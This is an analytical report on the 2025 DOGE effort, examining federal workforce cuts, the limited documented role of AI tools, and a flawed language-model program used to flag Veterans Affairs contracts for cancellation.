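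Farrell's claim is about ideas, particularly ideas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, he wrote that claims about AGI were "plausibly" among the reasons people used to justify DOGE. He recalled talking, before the project properly got going, to someone close to DOGE but not formally part of it. When Farrell suggested that tearing out the government's capacity to make decisions would hurt the country, the person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, "so what?", since AGI would arrive by late 2026. Farrell's paper with Shalizi repeats the anecdote and states the link more firmly, though still as one cause among many.

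One remark by an unnamed person outside the organization is weak evidence, but there is better evidence that the idea was circulating. Farrell and Shalizi cite a 2025 essay that argued for "DOGEmaxing", which meant letting software replace the state while private forms of governance moved in. It is harder to show that such writing influenced the officials who gave the orders. In his Programmable Mutter post announcing the paper, Farrell says he would be startled to learn that the budget director, Russell Vought, had been reading the online manifestos behind some of this thinking. Musk left early and Vought stayed, so a belief in imminent AGI probably explains DOGE's early recklessness better than the year as a whole.

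Harvard professor Danielle Allen also emphasized ideology. The Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing* reports her view that DOGE was carrying out an extreme vision of the role technology and a few of its wealthiest leaders should have in the world. An ideology like that could drive people to dismantle an agency even if they used no technology more advanced than email.

### DOGE as ordinary management

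Others saw little new in DOGE. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Reinventing Government, Al Gore's efficiency drive of the 1990s, "DOGE 1.0" and described DOGE as its natural heir. On this view, mainstream Democrats used to cut waste too. Moynihan, in *DOGE*, reports the comparison but rejects it, arguing that DOGE is not a government commission.

Farrell writes on Programmable Mutter that many reformers on the center-left and center-right want a more effective bureaucracy, and that they and DOGE can sound alike. But in his account, the reformers want to trust officials more and free them from red tape so that they can respond to the public, while the thinking behind DOGE starts from the premise that officials should respond to the person at the top. If he is right, the same chatbot could help distribute discretion among officials in one government and concentrate it at the top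 in another.

Some people familiar with consulting and private equity also thought the alarm was misplaced. New owners who want to cut a company's costs often send in a few analysts, give them administrator accounts and let them skip the usual approvals. To people who had seen this happen, DOGE's arrival at the Treasury looked like a normal shake-up, and talk of a coup seemed odd because coups don't usually begin with hiring data scientists. But a company's owners can close a department whenever they like, whereas a president is dealing with offices that Congress created and money that Congress appropriated. People who take over governments also often start by pushing aside the professionals and giving their own staff access to the money.

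This dispute is about who had authority to do what. Neither side needs AI to make its case, and their arguments would be the same even if the analysts at the Treasury had used only spreadsheets.

Using AI to look for savings was not new either. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development, including one that searched for fraudulent medical billing. DiNapoli notes that the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all issued directives encouraging agencies to adopt AI. In its April 2025 directive, the current administration tells agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach". So we can infer little about the politics of 2025 just from an agency having an AI tool that year.

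### What researchers on power concentration made of it

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem for people choosing a career, does not mention DOGE, Trump or anything the administration did in 2025. Hadshar, who wrote it, illustrates the danger with a fictional company whose AI learns to do AI research in 2029, and says she has no real-world actors in mind.

The omission may reflect the guide's subject, which is a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Nothing in 2025 came near that. The omission may also be tactful, since Hadshar warns that efforts to prevent power grabs can backfire, recommends less adversarial language, and says in a footnote that the line between backsliding and an executive coup is "blurry and political". It is therefore poor evidence that AI was unimportant in 2025, but people who think AI drove the expansion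 of executive power can't cite the guide as support.

Few people have published probabilities. In August 2025, the host of AXRP asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. He said 10 percent, about the same as his figure for AI itself taking over, but he called the number "very made up" and did not give a time frame.

His reasons were that he expected very few companies to develop superhuman AI, thought the government could gain a lot of control over how they used it, and believed their chief executives would want more influence. As an example of an executive seeking influence, he cited Musk, whom he accused of altering the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, so that it promoted political views Musk liked. His reasons had little to do with the administration's first months and did not include DOGE. He also thought an executive might balk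 at something as blatant as building a secretly loyal AI, and that the technical part might fail. He tried assigning a 40 percent chance to each of two such steps, which gives 16 percent when multiplied, but wondered whether the total should be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup.

Davidson did not present the 10 percent as a revision of an earlier figure. No other named researcher seems to have published an estimate revised up or down because of what happened in 2025.

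## Did AI cut the federal workforce or replace the people who left?

In 2025 the US government lost staff faster than in any year since the 1990s, mostly because it paid people to leave and hired few new ones. AI had very little documented role in those losses. It is harder to establish whether people or software have done the departed employees' work since.

### How many people left

Published totals for departures range from 317,000 to 387,000, mainly because the counts cover different dates and agencies. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, gave the lowest figure in December 2025 as the expected total for the year, according to Transport Topics' *Government Says Fed Workforce Down 317,000 Workers in 2025*. A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Shrink Federal Workforce Across Nearly All Agencies* (2026) reported more than 322,000 departures since Trump took office. OPM publishes each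 month's records about a month late, so neither figure was based on complete data for December.

Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) used the full year's records and counted 348,219 departures. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counted 377,722, using data that the office (GAO) collected from 22 agencies. GAO's count covers ten more days than Pew's and includes people who moved from one agency to another, whom Pew leaves out. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* has the highest total, 386,826. It covers more agencies than GAO could and runs into January 2026.

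Counts of new hires differ even more. Kupor's was 68,000, as reported in FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*, while Pew counts 116,912 and GAO 127,360. The net change is steadier. Pew puts it at nearly 238,000 people, or 10.3 percent of the workforce, and GAO at about 256,000, or 11.3 percent. OPM's *Workforce Changes* gives a net loss of 258,108 from the inauguration to September 2026, with some defense records missing. The figure of more than 260,000 departures in People Matters is therefore probably a net figure too. (Checking such numbers has recently become harder. In December 2026 OPM disabled two public dashboards while it reviewed the data behind them, according to Heckman (2026), in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess 'extent' of information*.)

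Many of these people would have left anyway, since 192,562 people left in 2024. Compared with that year, departures rose by about 156,000 and hires fell by about 147,000. Reduced hiring therefore accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two years, and it requires only a memo telling agencies to stop hiring.

### The routes out

GAO also sorted the departures at the 22 agencies by how employees left, using the codes agencies enter in their personnel systems. The last column adds what is known about AI's role.

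| Route | People | Share | Documented part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other resignations and retirements | 172,527 | 45.7% | None known |
| Paid resignation offers | 128,589 | 34.0% | A language model reportedly sorted replies |
| Other removals, including expired temporary jobs | 39,848 | 10.5% | None known |
| Early retirement during a layoff or reorganization | 10,243 | 2.7% | None known |
| Dismissal on probation | 6,697 | 1.8% | None known |
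| Formal layoff | 6,331 | 1.7% | Rule-based software, probably not AI |
| Resignation or retirement to avoid dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% | None known |
| Transfers, deaths and others | 11,252 | 3.0% | None known |

The paid offer was the largest new route out of the federal workforce. It went to most employees at once, so nobody had to select individuals. Agency heads could exempt jobs they considered critical, and OPM's *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real* reports that they did so extensively, sometimes for whole components. According to Rozenshtein, a model sorted the one-word replies, which was convenient but not necessary.

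About 154,000 people signed up for the program in the first half of the year, but fewer left through it. Some changed their minds, turned out to be ineligible or left by another route, and some agencies cancelled approvals to avoid losing critical staff. OPM's latest total for departures under the program is 141,084, which includes agencies missing from GAO's count.

Kupor called 92 percent of the year's departures voluntary. They were voluntary on paper, but many people resigned because they expected to be fired. *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, quotes a former Social Security employee who thought it "better just to take it voluntarily". Talk of AI could have added to the fear. But reports that a language model would judge whose job mattered appeared after the first government-wide resignation offer had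 closed, so they could have influenced only the later rounds that individual agencies ran.

Probationary employees, usually people in their first year or two in a job, were the easiest to fire because they lacked full civil service protection. OPM told agencies to identify those they should not keep. About 24,000 received termination notices in February and March. Two federal judges ordered agencies to take them back, but higher courts stayed both orders. GAO's total for the whole year is only 6,697. Agencies needed only the start dates in their personnel files to find these employees. Keeping the best recruits would have required reading their evaluations. A language model could have helped with that, but nobody has documented one being used that way.

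Formal layoffs were rarer than the publicity suggests. Kupor put the number at 17,000 in December, but the Partnership for Public Service counted 10,436 using OPM's records. Kupor's number may include layoffs that agencies announced but never completed. GAO's count of 6,331 is lower still because the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which sent aid abroad, gave it no data. USAID and the health department together account for 78 percent of the Partnership's total.

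USAID came closer than any other agency to complete closure, with its staff falling from 4,895 to 258. Officials don't have to compare employees when they close an agency, so there is little for an AI model to do. Kristen Cordell, a senior adviser at the State Department until August 2025, watched it happen and later ran coaching for colleagues who had lost their jobs. *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*, which she wrote with Adrian Brown for Nextgov/FCW, warns about AI and federal jobs but still calls the cuts "political, not technological".

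### AutoRIF and the staff lists

The software most often mentioned in connection with the layoffs is AutoRIF, which the Defense Department built about twenty years ago. Its name comes from "reduction in force", the official term for a layoff. In February 2025 Wired reported that DOGE engineers were modifying AutoRIF. In *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, an analysis for a privacy group, Kunkler (2025) described a new worry among federal workers that an algorithm would fire them.

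In a federal layoff, the agency first decides which positions to abolish. It then ranks everyone doing similar work by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings, on a list called a retention register, and lets people go from the bottom. Some employees who lose their positions have a right to take the job of someone ranked lower, who may then displace someone else. AutoRIF applies these rules and produces the register.

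The best-documented staff lists made by software therefore came from fixed rules. The same records always give the same list, and an employee's lawyer can check it line by line. A program like that isn't AI in the sense used here. DOGE could have added a language model to the new version, and in March 2025 Kunkler still found it unclear what the engineers had changed, but later accounts don't suggest that they added one. In a Reuters story carried by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, four unnamed people described a web version that was easier to use and produced layoff targets much faster than the manual process. It was renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool. OPM's *Reductions in Force*, a page of services for agencies, presents it as an automated tool for generating retention registers.

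A federal human resources employee told Wired that someone still had to confirm all the data for the lists by hand, according to Straight Arrow News' *DOGE altering 20-year-old DOD software to automate firing of workers*.

Even as conventional software, the new version probably came too late to matter much in 2025. It was nearly ready for agencies when Musk was stepping back from DOGE in the spring. The health department, which had more layoffs than almost any other agency, had already restructured in April. After that, legal obstacles held agencies back, not the time it took to draw up lists. A federal judge paused large layoffs at about 20 agencies until the Supreme Court lifted the order. In November, Congress cancelled the layoffs that agencies had begun since October 1 and blocked new ones until the end of January. The law also normally requires 60 days' notice of a layoff, which gives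 employees time to sue before they lose their jobs. An agency therefore usually can't finish a layoff before a judge acts, as the invented grant office could with its work.

Even if software were responsible for every formal layoff, it would account for only 2.7 percent of the people who left, according to the Partnership's figures.

### The "five things" emails

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, federal employees received an email with the subject line "What did you do last week?" It asked them to reply with about five bullet points by midnight on Monday and to copy their managers. *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?* (Ezell, 2025), a memo by OPM's acting director, reproduces the text. The email contained no threat, but Musk wrote on X that a failure to reply would count as a resignation.

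On the day of the deadline, NBC reported that the replies would go into a large language model (LLM), which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". NBC Bay Area attributes this to three people with knowledge of the system. Musk denied it, according to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses to Musk's productivity* in the Independent. "No LLM needed here," he wrote in a post quoted by uPolitics. He described the exercise as a check that the employee "had a pulse" and could answer an email.

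That summer Kupor indicated that OPM had used AI to analyze the emails, contradicting Musk's denial, but said the analysis probably wasn't in-depth. FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets 'five bullets' emails for federal workers* reports this along with OPM's decision to stop collecting the replies. Kupor did not say that a model had judged anybody's job. Rozenshtein's lecture went further than the evidence by treating this as something DOGE had done.

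There is also no known case of anyone losing a job over a reply to the "five things" emails. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Drops Weekly 'Five Things' Email Requirement* cites a defense official who said the department was not aware of any disciplinary action resulting from them. The Pentagon is the largest federal employer, but the official's statement doesn't cover other agencies.

The emails also show how much friction remained. A leader who knew what each of two million people did last week, without asking their managers, would have significantly more control, and reading that many replies every week would almost require a language model. But some agencies told their staff to answer carefully, and some department heads told theirs not to answer at all, which left fewer replies for a model to summarize. After several months OPM gave the job back to managers, who, Kupor said, had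 other ways to know what their teams were doing.

### A chatbot at the government's landlord

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings and buys supplies for other agencies, is a good place to look for evidence that AI replaced the people who left. The agency lost a large part of its staff, it had its own chatbot, and one of its officials, Thomas Shedd, was keen on automation.

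The chatbot, GSAi, was in development for months before DOGE sped up its release. About 150 employees tried it in February 2025, and by March some 1,500 had access, according to Fortune, citing Wired. That was about one in nine of the 13,391 employees GSA had at the end of 2024. Employees were to use it for "general" tasks. A chatbot of this kind can draft an email or summarize a document. It may well save time, but there is no published measurement of how much, or of whether GSA eliminated any jobs because of it.

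GSA lost 5,180 people over the year and hired 232. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026) found that GSA's Public Buildings Service cut staff by 45 percent without first working out which skills it would need. One customer agency had to delay disposing of unneeded space because the service had too few cost estimators left. GSA also tried to automate the collection of data on how full its buildings were, but the automated method fell short of expectations, employees said in Federal News Network's *After DOGE-era cuts, GSA resumes hiring, scrutinizes in-office attendance for employees* (2026).

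In March 2026, GSA's buildings service told staff it wanted to hire about 400 people over six months, starting where the need was greatest. By August, GSA was looking to hire considerably more people (Government Executive, *GSA looks to 'meaningfully increase' hiring to replenish its workforce*, 2026). If GSAi had been doing the work of those who left, the agency would have had less reason to hire.

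Most other agencies got a general-purpose chatbot later. The government licensed ChatGPT for all of them in August 2025, for one dollar. By then the great majority of those who took the paid offer had already agreed to leave, so agencies can't have based their decision to let them go on experience with ChatGPT, though they may have hoped to get a tool like it.

### Phone lines and regulations

The Social Security Administration did automate some work. In late February 2025, DOGE said the agency would shrink from 57,000 employees to 50,000 while putting customer service first. By April, people who requested a callback about their claims waited three hours on average. The agency moved about 2,000 remaining employees into field offices, call centers and claims processing, and upgraded its phone technology, including an automated voice agent for routine calls. Waits had fallen by July, although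 Brookings found that problems persisted.

Some callers got answers from software instead of a person. It is unclear how many fewer employees the agency needed as a result, because the reassigned staff started answering phones at about the same time. The agency did reach its target, with 49,988 employees in January 2026 and only 91 hires in all of the previous year. But this kind of replacement adds little to a president's power, because the people who answer routine questions about payments could not block his policies, and the software doesn't give him control over anything new.

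Writing and repealing regulations involves far more discretion, and here DOGE's promises were much larger. In July 2025, the Washington Post obtained an internal DOGE presentation with a plan to eliminate half of all federal rules by the first anniversary of the inauguration. According to the presentation, its AI tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing department regulations in under two weeks and had written all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Housing department employees confirmed that they had seen AI used this way, though one said that it had misread the law in places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

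The tool's decisions are only recommendations. To repeal a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the important ones and be ready to defend its reasons in court. AI can speed up the drafting and help sort the comments, but it doesn't remove the waiting or the lawsuits. By the anniversary, agencies had repealed far fewer than half of the rules. There seems to be no public count of rules repealed because of the tool, so nobody can attribute any repeals to it. Some may have started with its suggestions, but only the agencies' own files would show which.

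AI drafting of new rules is at an even earlier stage. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts, and had already used it to draft an aviation rule that was not yet published. The department's top lawyer told staff that the aim was "good enough" rules. If this becomes routine, a few political appointees could produce rules that used to need the cooperation of many career lawyers and engineers. Forethought and Rozenshtein worry about this mechanism, but a single unpublished draft is far from routine use.

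### Who does the work now

Much of the work went back to the people who used to do it. Brookings recorded 25,747 cases of the administration firing employees and then taking them back. About half followed court orders, and in another quarter the agency acted before a court ruled or without any ruling. The Energy Department fired 350 people from the office that looks after nuclear weapons and reversed the decision within a day. The IRS tried to bring back 700 revenue agents and officers who had accepted the paid offer to leave, after finding skill gaps. These numbers come from news reports and press releases because the government keeps no public tally.

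Agencies also hired new people. The Partnership for Public Service matched 20,557 employees who left through the paid offer with people hired by June 2026 into the same occupation and the same part of the same agency. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that more than 8,600 of those hires came before the departing employee was off the payroll. OPM objects that the occupational categories are broad enough to exaggerate the matches. It adds that, even on the Partnership's figures, more than 85 percent of the people who took the offer had no matching replacement, which it regards as proof that the reductions were "real and lasting".

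OPM's arithmetic is right, and it leaves about 119,000 jobs where some form of replacement by software could have happened. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad 2026) looked at which occupations the government had stopped filling. Between January and August 2026 it hired one food inspector, against nearly 300 in a typical year. Veterans Affairs hired six claims examiners instead of about 1,000, and the IRS hired one revenue agent instead of about 370. A chatbot can't inspect a slaughterhouse in person. Deciding a disability claim is closer to what a language model can do, so Veterans Affairs' claims offices would be a sensible place to look for replacement. We can't tell from hiring figures alone whether the work went to colleagues, contractors or machines, or stopped.

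The administration mostly says that some of the work should stop. OPM says its approach is to end spending that the law doesn't require and that adds no value to the public, then concentrate on priorities. The White House told Fox Business (*Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*) that the smaller workforce would save taxpayers a projected $29 billion a year. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the cuts, estimates that paying people not to work cost between $11.1 billion and $15.1 billion. If both figures are correct, the savings would cover that cost in about half a year, though neither figure includes what is lost when, for example, fewer agents collect taxes. A president can reasonably claim to have made the government more efficient by having it do less, and that argument doesn't depend on AI.

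When Kupor does talk about AI, he presents it as a way to help staff get more done. In May 2026 he said it wouldn't completely replace federal workers, and he was promoting a program to bring in about 1,000 engineers for two-year terms, according to WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026).

The government's own AI inventories also fit poorly with large-scale replacement. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 reported uses in 2025, up 69 percent in a year, but five large agencies accounted for over half of them. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60 percent of the uses were pilots or at an earlier stage. Brookings also gives enough detail to estimate how many uses each of five agencies reported, and these estimates can be compared with GAO's staffing figures.

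| Agency | AI uses reported in 2025 (approximate) | Change in staff, December 2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 445 | −19.6% |
| Veterans Affairs | 370 | −7.3% |
| Justice | 315 | −8.8% |
| Homeland Security | 240 | −0.9% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | −13.7% |

Across these five agencies, heavier AI use did not go with larger staff losses. It probably would have if AI had been replacing the people who left. Homeland Security used plenty of AI and kept nearly all its staff, because the administration wanted more immigration enforcement. The Education Department lost 46 percent of its employees, though agencies of its size reported an average of 48 AI uses. The comparison is crude because it covers only five agencies, may count a trivial transcription tool the same as a system that handles millions of claims, and relies on inventories that leave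 out the Defense Department and anything DOGE deployed itself. A tool used by a handful of people at DOGE could have mattered more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

DOGE may even have slowed the spread of AI, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). The previous administration had been recruiting AI specialists since late 2023, so many of them were still on probation, and easy to fire, when the cuts began. GSA closed 18F, a team that built digital services for other agencies. According to OPM data reported by MeriTalk, 8,910 information technology workers took the paid offer and 435 were laid off. Those who stayed had heard officials link AI to job cuts, which gave them a reason to stall pilots or wait for the newcomers to leave. Courts also found that DOGE staff had looked at private records without being able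 to show a legitimate need, and Brookings expects this to make agencies warier of sharing data.

Reported uses of AI grew by more than two thirds in the year that DOGE supposedly held adoption back. That doesn't rule out a slowdown, because part of the rise comes from clearer instructions about what to report, and growth could have been faster with the specialists still there. Brookings has no comparison with a government that DOGE left alone, so "may have" is the right wording. Its account of resistant staff suggests a problem with replacing officials with software. The officials have to help install it, and they are less likely to help if they think they will lose their jobs to it.

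In 2026 the administration turned back to hiring. The Daily Record's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026) reports that Kupor confirmed the need to rehire for some skills, and that new hiring rules are meant to align the workforce with the president's agenda and give the White House more influence over who is hired. A president who can choose the next hundred thousand officials gains a good deal of control over the bureaucracy without needing a language model.

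## How did an AI tool help cancel Veterans Affairs contracts?

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), wrote a program that asked a language model which contracts VA could do without. VA runs 170 hospitals and has given totals ranging from 76,000 to about 90,000 contracts. Somebody has to decide which contracts to end, whereas officials seldom had to pick out employees one by one, because most of the people who left the government in 2025 resigned or retired.

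Outsiders know an unusual amount about this program because a source gave the code to ProPublica (2025). The code came on an SD card with results from some early runs, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). The reporters showed the material to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, all of whom found the program flawed. Lavingia, who explained his choices in an interview, had founded Gumroad, a small e-commerce company, but had no background in health care or government and no formal training in AI. He started at VA on March 17 and finished the first version the next day, using AI to help write it.

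### How the program worked

The program sent the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of a contract to a model made by OpenAI. On the first pass, the model had to extract details such as the contract number and total value. On the second, it received the same text, labeled the contract as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, or not, and gave a reason.

The tool read only the first few pages of each contract, which contain little more than a summary. ProPublica noted in a separate walkthrough of the code that OpenAI's models could take more than fifty times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that VA already had a contract for.

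The prompt ranked contracts by how far they were from patient care. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and was not munchable. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA's own staff could not take over. Contracts "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were munchable, as were diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and work that VA could easily do itself.

The prompt didn't define many of the terms the model had to use to judge contracts, including "core medical/benefits", "necessary" consultants, and DEI. It instructed the model to consider whether medical equipment was "critical" and whether a price was "reasonable", but included no prices to compare. It also didn't explain how VA works or which contracts the law requires. Waldo Jaquith, an Obama appointee who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, said that judging whether a contract is reasonably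 priced is hard for a human.

In practice, the model relied mainly on two tests. Nearly every reason it generated included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and a third included the claim that VA could do the work in-house. Moving work in-house was hard to reconcile with the rest of the administration's program, since VA had a hiring freeze and was aiming to cut around 80,000 jobs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that some of these services are cheaper to buy from outside, and that moving them in-house could draw staff away from patients.

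The model leaned toward cancelling contracts at least partly because of how DOGE staff edited its prompt. Lavingia said one passage probably dated from a session in which a colleague complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to an error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly.

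### What it got wrong

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it had received an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it had picked an irrelevant number off the page. Together those 1,100 contracts would have come to more than $37 billion. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), the whole portfolio of roughly 90,000 was worth a little over $67 billion, so checking the total would have exposed the problem. The correct values were also available in USASpending, a public database that can be searched without a language model.

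A wrong contract value didn't necessarily lead to a wrong flag, because the model judged whether a contract was "munchable" in a separate pass. But officials choosing from the list might reasonably start with the contracts that appear to cost the most.

Other mistakes directly affected which contracts the model flagged. It marked several contracts for office internet service as "munchable" because connectivity is several steps removed from patients. It labeled audit and compliance work "soft services", although in one case its output also described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing. It also flagged a core part of VA's purchasing system.

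One contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. The lifts were described in the contract as critical safety devices, but the model recorded every field as "not found". It then classified the contract as meeting the criteria for cancellation, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support.

Nobody has published an overall error rate for the flags. Calculating one would require agreement on which contracts VA needs, which is partly a political question. The VA secretary might see a leadership coaching contract as waste, while a hospital director might see it as good management.

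### How many flagged contracts VA cancelled

Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. He said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before a decision. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Many people inside VA told reporters they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

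The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It is hard to say how many contracts VA cancelled, whether or not the tool had flagged them. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) describes the most careful count, which comes from a review by VA's inspector general. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee had earlier found 655 cancellations, ProPublica reported.

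| Count | Contracts | Details |
|---|---|---|
| VA's plan, late February 2025 | About 875 | VA halted it after a day |
| VA's announcement, March 3 | 585 | VA gave no list |
| VA's list for Congress, May 16 | 446 | Inspector general found 357 terminated, 11 reinstated and 78 never terminated |
| Senate Democrats, January 20 to May 30 | 655 | Taken from federal contracting databases |
| VA's claim to Congress, July | 1,667 | Inspector general found 366 terminated, including 17 later reinstated |
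| Inspector general, September 2026 | 435 | VA terminated another 100 but reinstated them |

The Senate count is higher than the inspector general's, perhaps because it included every contract VA had "terminated for convenience", the standard procedure for ending a contract when the supplier has done nothing wrong. Agencies also do this in ordinary years. The July figure was inflated because it included 974 supply contracts, for things like prosthetics and wheelchair ramps, that VA had not terminated. An official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended", according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026).

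Reporters confirmed that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the tool's list by June 2025. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another was for blood sample analysis in a research project, and a third was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The true number is probably higher, because the reporters had to check contracts against public records and then find people who knew about the work.

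How many of the flagged contracts VA cancelled is unknown, but the totals set an upper limit. Even if all 655 contracts in the Senate count had been on the tool's list, about two thirds of the flagged contracts would not have been cancelled. By the inspector general's figures, at least 73 percent were not, even counting the 100 reinstated contracts as cancelled. VA clearly didn't cancel everything on the list. This fits Lavingia's account of human review, but it would also fit if officials had mostly ignored what he gave them.

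### The cancellations that came first

VA was looking for contracts to cut well before Lavingia arrived. According to an internal email of February 4, published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025), VA had one DOGE employee, who was focused on identifying wasteful contracts. On February 21, department leaders gave officials less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions and get the necessary approvals. Some offices didn't finish, but on February 25 VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives told officials to go ahead with the terminations.

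Trump's order giving agencies 30 days to review their contracts came the following day, so the deadline can't have started the VA cuts, although it may have kept up the pressure to make them.

Employees had little opportunity to argue for keeping a contract. One recalled getting just a few hours. An internal email told staff to explain in a single sentence of no more than 255 characters why a contract was essential to the health system's legal purposes. The language model later received far more text than that, 2,500 words of each contract.

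VA paused the cancellations after the list of about 875 contracts leaked. It removed about 300 contracts from the list after another week of review, as Military Times' *After review VA scales back plans for contract cancellations* (2025) reported, and announced the remaining 585 cancellations on March 3. VA described this as a deliberate process in which the career employees responsible for a contract could stop its cancellation. Democratic and independent lawmakers responded, in a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), that VA had ordered the cancellations before listening to its experts. They quoted VA Secretary Doug Collins's statement that the department "rapidly reversed and restored" services in response to feedback from specialists.

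The inspector general's findings partly support both sides. VA had procedures for reviewing contracts, its contracting officials generally followed federal purchasing rules, and the number of proposed cancellations fell as reviews continued. But instructions came from several offices at once, with lists in inconsistent formats, and VA had no database to track them until April. Bureaucracy Times reports at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts.

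Several of the tool's faults also appeared in work that, as far as anyone has reported, involved no AI. VA told Congress in May that its terminated contracts were worth $120.9 billion, well above its figure for the entire portfolio. It listed one contract at more than $21 billion when the real value was about $74 million. Officials blamed employees who didn't know contracting terms and a dashboard that miscalculated values. Undefined terms were also a problem in both processes. In a March letter published by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2025), House members had to ask VA what it meant by "mission critical".

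### Would VA have cancelled fewer contracts without the tool?

Lavingia defended the tool by saying that reviewing 90,000 contracts in 30 days would have been impossible without AI, according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025). But he told ProPublica that even with code it was "not really possible". He seems to have been right the second time, since VA was still reviewing its contracts in June, more than two months after the deadline.

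One engineer couldn't have read all 90,000 contracts, but VA had nearly 500,000 employees. At 250 words a minute, a person needs ten minutes to read the 2,500 words of a contract that the model processed. Reading that much of every contract would take 15,000 hours, or about 90 people working full time for a month. Only about ten of the 30 days remained when Lavingia wrote his program, so the job would have required roughly 200 people. That would have been expensive and tedious, but an organization that size could have done it. Employees who knew the hospitals would probably also have recognized what a ceiling lift is for.

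VA hadn't run out of contracts to consider cancelling, either. Staff had already reviewed nearly 2,000 professional services contracts by March 3, two weeks before the tool existed, and VA announced 585 cancellations as a result. The inspector general later found only 535 terminations over the whole campaign, including those VA reversed, which is fewer than VA had announced before Lavingia's first day. The two totals don't cover all the same contracts, because VA dropped some and added others each week. But objections from staff and Congress and the work of closing each contract held the total down, and a longer list of suggestions doesn't help with either.

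A search by keyword or category would have found most of what VA cut. Of the 435 terminated contracts, 375 were for consulting, mainly management consulting, program management and communications. Federal contract records already label purchases by type, and words like "coaching" or "executive support" would have picked out many of the services VA said it was cancelling. Lavingia had a suitable tool, another program he published that scanned internal PDFs for terms related to DEI, climate and other subjects, according to *Founder Sahil Lavingia says he was booted from DOGE*. A word search of the full text might have worked better for DEI than the language model, which flagged very few contracts for it, probably because such details rarely appear in the first few pages.

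The Department of Homeland Security offers a rough comparison. In 2025 it sorted more than 17,000 contracts into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other", and its component agencies then recommended which to end. GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) examined the results. MeriTalk's summary of it lists 438 full or partial terminations between January 20 and the end of September, and mentions no AI tool. That is almost exactly VA's total, from a much smaller portfolio. The two departments buy different things, and Homeland Security may have used software that nobody mentioned, but its figures make it hard to argue that an agency needed a language model to cancel a few hundred contracts.

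The tool is most likely to have made a difference in the 60 terminated contracts that were not for consulting. A search for consulting contracts would not have found one to maintain a gene sequencer, but a program that judged contracts by how directly they involved patient care might have. If the tool caused all 60 of these cancellations and none of the consulting ones, AI's share of the 435 would be about 14 percent. If it caused only the two dozen that reporters confirmed, the share would be about 6 percent. Both figures are guesses. VA may have picked some of these contracts in February, which would lower the share, and the tool may have led officials to consulting contracts they had missed, which would raise it.

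The tool let someone who had never worked in a hospital or a government office rank VA's contracts within about a week, without asking anyone who managed them. If leaders could act on such a ranking directly, they would no longer depend on those managers. VA's leaders still did, because a contracting officer had to sign each termination letter and negotiate the settlement. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reported that Lavingia wrote that he never got approval to put into regular use anything that would actually improve people's lives. DOGE dismissed him in May after he gave an interview about his work.

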